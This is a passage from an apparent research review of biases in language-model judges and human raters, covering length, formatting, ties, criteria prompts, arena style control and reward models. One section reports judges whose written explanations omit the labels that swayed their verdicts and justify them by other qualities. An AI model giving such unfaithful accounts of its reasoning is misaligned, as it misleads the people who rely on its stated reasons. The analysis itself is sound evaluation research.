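Some of the combined strategy's success comes from ties. About a quarter of the human labels are ties, so a judge that never declares one can't match more than 76% of them. With the basic prompt, Flash declared 17 ties and Llama 14. The combined strategy raised these counts to 65 and 80. Asking in both orders with the basic prompt was enough to produce well over half of the two judges' gains. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.5%.

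Reasoning alone did better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and that of three other judges by 3 or 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not change. In the earlier LLMBar experiment, GPT-4 lost accuracy when it reasoned under detailed rules, so the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the judge and on the rest of the prompt.

A strategy can raise a judge's agreement with people by reducing its mistakes about content, while leaving its preference for Markdown unchanged. Under the combined strategy, Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but its formatting score rose too, from +0.68 to +0.73, where +1 means always choosing Markdown. The formatting scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama fell only slightly, from +0.76 to +0.74 and from +0.40 to +0.35.

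Written reasoning reduced the preference for formatting more, lowering Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to +0.60. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.15 either way, so the reductions are likely but not certain. At these scores, the two judges would still choose Markdown in 75% and 80% of the pairs if neither declared ties. Reasoning also seems to have somewhat increased the judges' preference for long answers. The five judges' average length score rose from +0.18 to +0.30, and no judge's score fell.

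Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting before judging or telling judges to disregard it. The paper's descriptions of its strategies don't mention such an instruction. Yin and colleagues tested one, but on pairs with one correct and one wrong solution, where formatting already had little influence. This leaves open whether a warning would weaken the preference for Markdown between two equally good answers, where that preference is strongest.

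### When criteria give a cue somewhere to count

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that a list of criteria can make a bias worse. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries that had the same content, but one summary in each pair was padded or had a more confident tone. The basic prompt asked which summary was better overall. The criteria prompt added, "Evaluate along the following criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness, fluency." A third prompt had the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and then base its scores and verdict only on those notes.

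| Prompt | Verdicts in 100 that moved to the padded summary | Verdicts in 100 that moved to the confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| List of criteria | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Quoted evidence first | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

A plausible reason is that criteria let the judge reward the cue as if it were a legitimate quality, such as by scoring padding as completeness or a confident tone as fluency. Requiring the judge to quote evidence makes this harder, because redundant sentences contain nothing new to quote.

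These results may overstate how well the evidence-first prompt works in practice. With that prompt, judges declared a tie on 82% to 94% of unaltered pairs with equal content, while with the basic prompt they almost never did. A tie is the correct verdict for such pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by padding. A fair test would need pairs in which one summary is better, to check that the judge still picks it. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, so the small differences between the basic prompt and the list of criteria are less certain than the large drop with quoted evidence.

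### Cues that explanations leave out

A judge's explanations can't be relied on to reveal bias, because they may leave out cues that affected the verdict. *The Silent Judge* had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of creative writing pieces. The experimenters labeled the texts with a claimed source (expert, human, language model or unknown) or date (1950 or 2025) and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Both judges favored texts dated 2025, and they favored experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead justified the verdicts by qualities of the text.

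A judge's explanation can mention a cue to dismiss it, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did with the claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. So if an explanation omits a label, the judge may have ignored the label or followed it. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the label and see whether the verdict changes.

Explanations can also follow a cue when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal and colleagues gave judges misleading labels about which summary a language model had written, and looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same. Mistral-7B's explanation was closer in wording to a description of the favored label than to the alternative in 43% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B's in 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' in 10% or less. The measure is crude because it relies on numerical similarity between texts, but it suggests that some judges adapt their reasons to whatever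 the prompt implies. With padding, 30% to 55% of explanations echoed the cue under the basic prompt, and 48% to 70% did under the list of criteria. So asking for more structured reasons can produce a more convincing case for a biased verdict.

This is also a problem for self-review, because a reviewer looking for "clear, specific evidence" of bias won't find it in an original explanation that cites the answer's depth and doesn't mention the label. Yin and colleagues' reviewer wasn't given an explanation, so it couldn't be misled by one.

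### Ignoring a cue or penalizing it

A judge warned about citations might stop giving credit for them or start marking answers down for having them. The second reaction, over-correction, replaces one unwritten criterion with its opposite. A test that puts the cue only on wrong answers can't distinguish the two reactions. In the citation test by Yin and colleagues, a judge with no knowledge of the facts could score 100% by always rejecting the answer with a citation. If the citations were on the correct answers instead, the same judge would score 0%.

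The gain from 78.8% to 90.6% could therefore include some over-correction, and nobody has repeated the test with the citations on the correct answers. The warning's wording guards against over-correction somewhat, since it tells the judge to ignore the "presence or absence of references". The length warning is more one-sided. It tells the judge not to penalize short answers or favor long ones, but it doesn't tell the judge not to penalize long ones. But accuracy on length hardly changed, which suggests that this warning caused neither correction nor over-correction.

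The clearest sign of over-correction comes from training rather than prompting. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on pairs in which attractive cues, such as citations, confident wording or elaborate formatting, had been added to the worse answers. The table shows the accuracy of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on a separate test of twelve cues, most of which favored the worse answer.

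| Training | Accuracy without the cues | Accuracy with the cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary pairs and pairs with cues | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Zhou and colleagues present the last row as robustness, and it is a large improvement on their test, but the judge had probably learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer. It was 5 points more accurate with the cues than without them, whereas a judge that ignored them would be about equally accurate either way. Adding the cues is unlikely to have simply made the pairs easier, because in the other rows, without the special training, it lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Training on this data would produce a bias against the cues, since the added answers with attractive cues were always the ones to reject.

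A judge that ignores a cue should be about equally accurate whether the cue is absent, on the worse answer, or on the better answer. The judges of 2026 failed this check on length because they penalized the better answer when it was padded. They followed the instruction to ignore length only in the sense that they didn't reward it.

The instruction may have contributed to that penalty, but it probably isn't the whole cause. GPT-4o received the same instruction and hardly reacted to padding. The 2026 judges also penalized invented citations more heavily than padding, though the prompt doesn't mention citations.

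A warning can make grading worse even when the judge follows it perfectly. A judge that ignores all references, as the citation warning instructs, can't be misled by a fake one, but it also doesn't credit a real source that supports the answer or penalize an invented one. That is reasonable in a test where every reference is fake. In a benchmark of research answers, where a good guideline would reward sound sources, the warning would remove part of what the judge is supposed to grade.

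## What human raters reward without being asked

A grading guideline is meant to describe what people want from an answer. If people favor long answers or tidy lists, a model judge that favors them too may only be applying a criterion that the guideline's author left out. Whether judges add criteria of their own depends on the feature of the answer. Records of what people reward without a guideline help show which features these are, as do experiments in which people and models judge the same pairs of answers.

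### Ratings from 1,396 people

The most detailed record comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which reanalyzes PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings by crowdworkers living in 35 countries. The 1,396 participants first rated how important qualities such as being "factual and informative" or "safe" were to them. Each then held up to seven conversations. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings.

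The reanalysis measured twelve text features of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. The other five, including length, lists and refusal wording such as "as an AI", matched no survey question. A regression compared answers to the same message, adjusting for the model that wrote them and their position on the screen. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed fixed.

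| Feature | Surveyed quality it stands for | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the user's message | helpful and relevant | +3.7 |
| Refusal or disclaimer wording | none | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.9 |
| Coherence | well-written and coherent | +1.6 |
| Caution phrases | safe | +0.05 |

Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

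The stand-ins are crude, so the result doesn't show that people care more about length than about truth. The one for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalized words, which is a poor way to tell whether an answer is correct. Participants also rated their chosen answers as more factual and informative when those answers were longer. They may have judged factuality partly by length, or the longer answers may have contained more facts.

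The ratings also date from late 2023. The models had a cap on answer length, the median answer had 57 words, and about one in eight stopped mid-sentence. An extra paragraph helps readers more when the answer is short, so the 5.6 points may not apply to today's much longer answers.

### Priorities, requests and reasons

Participants' priorities mostly did not predict how much they rewarded length. The relative importance they gave to the seven qualities added no detectable information about this. The one exception was that people who gave more absolute importance to an answer reflecting their values rewarded length somewhat less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had not expected this.

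Participants' written comments were a better guide to how much weight they gave length. After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight. The fitted slope is about −6 points for a participant who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations, roughly enough to cancel the average reward for length. Hardly anyone was that consistent, and a difference of one standard deviation in requests changed the weight by only 0.8 points. But the link held when the analysis used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just describing ratings they had already given.

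The likely reason is that a request, unlike a priority, names the feature. Someone who ranks factuality above creativity hasn't said whether they prefer 50 words or 150. The priorities were still meaningful, because participants gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on the same quality. People seem to know what they want in broad terms like "informative" or "safe", and word count is more specific than that. The comments are a rough measure, though, because the program that sorted them missed around four in five requests about length, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged weren't requests about length.

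The reasons people gave for their choices showed the same gap. Citing a reason such as helpfulness was much more strongly associated with how helpful the participant had found the answer (a standardized association of 0.55) than with its length (0.05). The judges in *The Silent Judge* likewise justified their verdicts by qualities of the text and didn't mention the label that had influenced them. People can leave out length sincerely, since a reader who finds a long answer more informative will report that it was informative.

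Unwritten criteria may get into grading through human ratings. Someone who writes a guideline from what people say they value will list accuracy, helpfulness and safety, but a model trained on those people's ratings can also learn to grade by length.

### Votes between anonymous chatbots

Much larger records come from arenas, websites where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better answer. The regression of such votes by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS was then the group behind Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites. The method gives each model a strength and adds terms for style:

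P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a relative difference, such as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word difference count for more between answers of 20 and 40 words (−0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (−0.02). As in length-controlled AlpacaEval, the weights γ are fitted to the votes, and leaving out the style terms after the fit gives a ranking adjusted for length and layout.

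In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to two rounds of votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained. The table uses the weights from both studies to show how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates whose interval includes zero; LMSYS gave no intervals.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
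|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18%* | +48% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% |
| Headers | +2% | −1%* | +12%* |
| Bold type | +2% | +25% | −1%* |

The two rounds of RSI Arena had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, which partly explains why the estimates vary so much. The features also tend to occur together, so the regression has to divide the credit between them. When LMSYS left length out, the figure for lists rose from 3% to 12%. The evidence that people tend to favor longer, more formatted answers is much stronger than the evidence for how much any one feature contributes.

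This adjustment, called style control, noticeably changed the 2024 ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. In May 2026, the site, now called Arena, began correcting for two more voter biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Both appeared when the site turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns.

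Users of other arenas also tend to prefer longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, though something else about the slower models could explain the preference.

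*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, and included length, formatting and several measures of language in one model. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% higher odds. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 17%. The association with length was much stronger among short answers (+45%) than among long ones (+6%). This supports the suspicion that PRISM overstates how much raters now reward length, because its answers were short.

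All of these are correlations in ordinary votes, so they can't show whether people like length itself or the content that comes with it.

### The same pairs for people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people and models pairs of answers that differed mainly in one cue: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) or vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions would carry traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and their majority vote decided the result.

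Seven models judged them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were given a guideline in a prompt. The other four were reward models, which developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to output a score. The table compares the reward models with people because the paper gives most of its exact figures for the reward models.

| Cue | People chose the version with the cue | Reward models chose it |
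|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | 90% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people |
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | far less than the models | about 61% |

The reward models' preferences matched people's on lists and nearly matched them on flattery. The models favored the longer version most of the time, while people usually chose the shorter one. The models showed no preference either way on jargon, which people clearly disliked.

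The prompted judges also favored the cues more than people did. They chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. The reward models did not show this exaggeration. The prompted judges disagreed with the human majority most often on length and vagueness.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because a majority of three exaggerates a preference. If each person independently picks the version with lists 80% of the time, the majority picks it in

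0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of pairs.

By the same formula, 34% for length corresponds to about 39% for a single person, and 21% for jargon to about 30%. The reward models' 60% and 48% are still well above those figures.

The raters also disagreed a lot about individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. That implies only about one majority in six was unanimous, no more than random voting would produce. People leaned toward the shorter version overall, but the majority on any one pair is an unreliable standard. The paper's headline figure, that reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, therefore includes a good deal of noise from the human votes. For vagueness, the three raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

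### Copying the choices without the reasons

People preferred short answers in this study, which seems to contradict PRISM and the arenas, where they rewarded long ones. But an ordinary long answer often includes more facts or options, while Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to add only words. The simplest reading is that people reward the extra content that usually comes with length and dislike length without it.

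If people generally dislike padding, the 2026 judges that marked down padded answers have moved toward human preferences, though they could still be penalizing it more than people would.

A reward model could learn to prefer jargon even though people don't. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 21% of the time. Technical terms probably appear more often in answers by a model that knows the subject, so a reward model trained only on the choices can learn to reward the terms themselves. Further training on pairs in which the answer with jargon was always rejected cut the reward models' preference for jargon by about 26 percentage points and barely changed their scores on a general benchmark.

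This explanation is best supported for the reward models, because their training data is public. It is only plausible for the prompted judges, which learned from other data that nobody outside their companies can inspect in the same way.

### Confidence, cheerfulness and order

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines how an answer's tone biases human raters. The researchers had models answer the same kinds of request in an ordinary, assertive or cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

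Language-model judges may resist confident wording better than the crowdworkers did, since it rarely misled the three judges that Yin and colleagues tested. But the tests are hard to compare, because the false answers shown to the judges were well-known misconceptions, while the crowdworkers had to check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

Human raters and model judges may prefer opposite emotional tones. Arena's *Sentiment Control* had a language model label the tone of chatbots' answers and compared the labels with human votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The judges of 2026, by contrast, often stopped preferring a good answer after it was rewritten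 in a cheerful tone. But those answers solved math and science questions, while the human votes concern everyday chat, where a friendly tone may suit the request.

Human raters sometimes show position bias too. In Compar:IA, the model in the first position won 49.94% of the votes, which is almost no bias. At Arena, users preferred the left-hand answer in chats that the site had interrupted with a comparison. They had come to talk to one model, so they may have been less careful. Language-model judges' position bias also varied with the setup.

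Studies disagree on how strongly people prefer formatted responses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the majority chose lists in about 90% of pairs, while the two people in Soumik's test chose Markdown 57% of the time. Majority voting accounts for part of the difference. The instructions may account for more, since Bharadwaj and colleagues told their raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses". Although Soumik's judges look biased compared with the 57%, several of them would look normal if the human baseline were 90%.

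Self-preference has no direct counterpart in these votes, because the voters wrote neither answer. The closest parallel is Arena's finding that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Voters may have grown used to one style, or the new answer may have fit better with the earlier turns. Loading time can sway a human voter but not a language-model judge, which receives both answers as finished text.

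### Giving people the guideline too

Most of these comparisons are unfair in one respect. Model judges in MT-Bench get a prompt instruction to ignore length and order, but Arena voters never receive it, so they break no rule by rewarding length. A fair test would give people and model judges the same instruction.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people and GPT-3.5 to compare answers based on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own subjective judgment. The preferred answers did not differ noticeably in length from the rejected ones in either group. GPT-3.5 agreed with a majority of three people about as often as a fourth person did (60.5% against 62.7%).

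The study doesn't establish that a shared list of criteria removes length bias. One small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the answers, with a limit of 128 tokens, so length had little room to matter. Length did affect GPT-3.5's judgments in the padded-list test. The criteria also didn't tell anyone to ignore length, so the study can't show whether people would obey such an instruction.

Hosking and colleagues found in one check that raters don't fully follow written instructions. They mixed in some answers that belonged to a different request, so an answer about making gin might appear under a question about shoes. The guideline told raters to mark factual errors "regardless of what the request said", so a true statement about gin should have passed. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. This looks like the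 halo effect that also appeared in judges' essay scores.

The instruction was precise, and raters had passed attention checks over 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters given several worked examples would do better. Until someone compares raters who see the sentence about length with raters who don't, we can't safely assume that a human baseline collected with it would be free of length bias.

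Which of two answers people prefer depends partly on whether they score each one separately or compare them directly. Bansal and colleagues had raters do both, and for 58% of pairs the scores implied a different result from the direct comparison. The figure was 59% when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In the examples they examined, people tended to give denser answers higher scores but to favor accuracy when comparing two answers side by side.

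### A shared error or a forgotten benefit

When people and model judges favor the same cue, both may be making the same mistake, or the guideline may have left out something useful. The evidence for a mistake is strongest for assertive wording. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' marks with a more careful check and found that the crowdworkers missed more errors when the wording was assertive, so a judge that copied them would make the same mistake.

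Lists look more like a real benefit that is missing from the guidelines. People preferred them even when the content was nearly the same, and an answer that is easier to scan can be more helpful. The evidence suggests that people prefer longer answers for the content that usually comes with length. A guideline that names completeness already covers that content, so a rule against rewarding length does no harm as long as the judge can tell added information from added words.

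Rankings are another, weaker test of whether formatting merely fools voters. If it does, removing its effect should bring an arena's ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks, and adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all of them. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. None of the changes from the formatting adjustment was statistically clear, and some benchmarks covered as few as ten models. Still, the results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, possibly because better models also format their answers better.

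In the same votes, however, bold type was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after a single question but only 3% higher odds in longer conversations. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance when they have more information. But users choose when to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

RSI Arena has an example of what happens when developers train on such votes. After the first round, each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens. The chatbot's rating relative to a fixed reference model rose from −207 to −35 points, which means its expected win rate against that model rose from about 23% to 45%. The ratings adjust for length and formatting, so the longer answers were probably also better. But the adjustment is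 a simple formula and may not fully remove the effect of so large a change.

Human votes are now also used directly in automatic grading. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the site has ranked models using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. Two weeks before that change, Arena added a separate ranking for factual accuracy, which votes alone can miss.

All this complicates the usual defense of language-model judges, that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Take pairs that are equal on the written criteria, and suppose each person picks the longer answer 60% of the time. Two people then agree in

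0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of these pairs.

A judge that follows an instruction to ignore length has no other basis for choosing, so it agrees with a person 50% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. If the people never received the instruction, a developer who selects judges by agreement with human votes will favor the judge that violates it.
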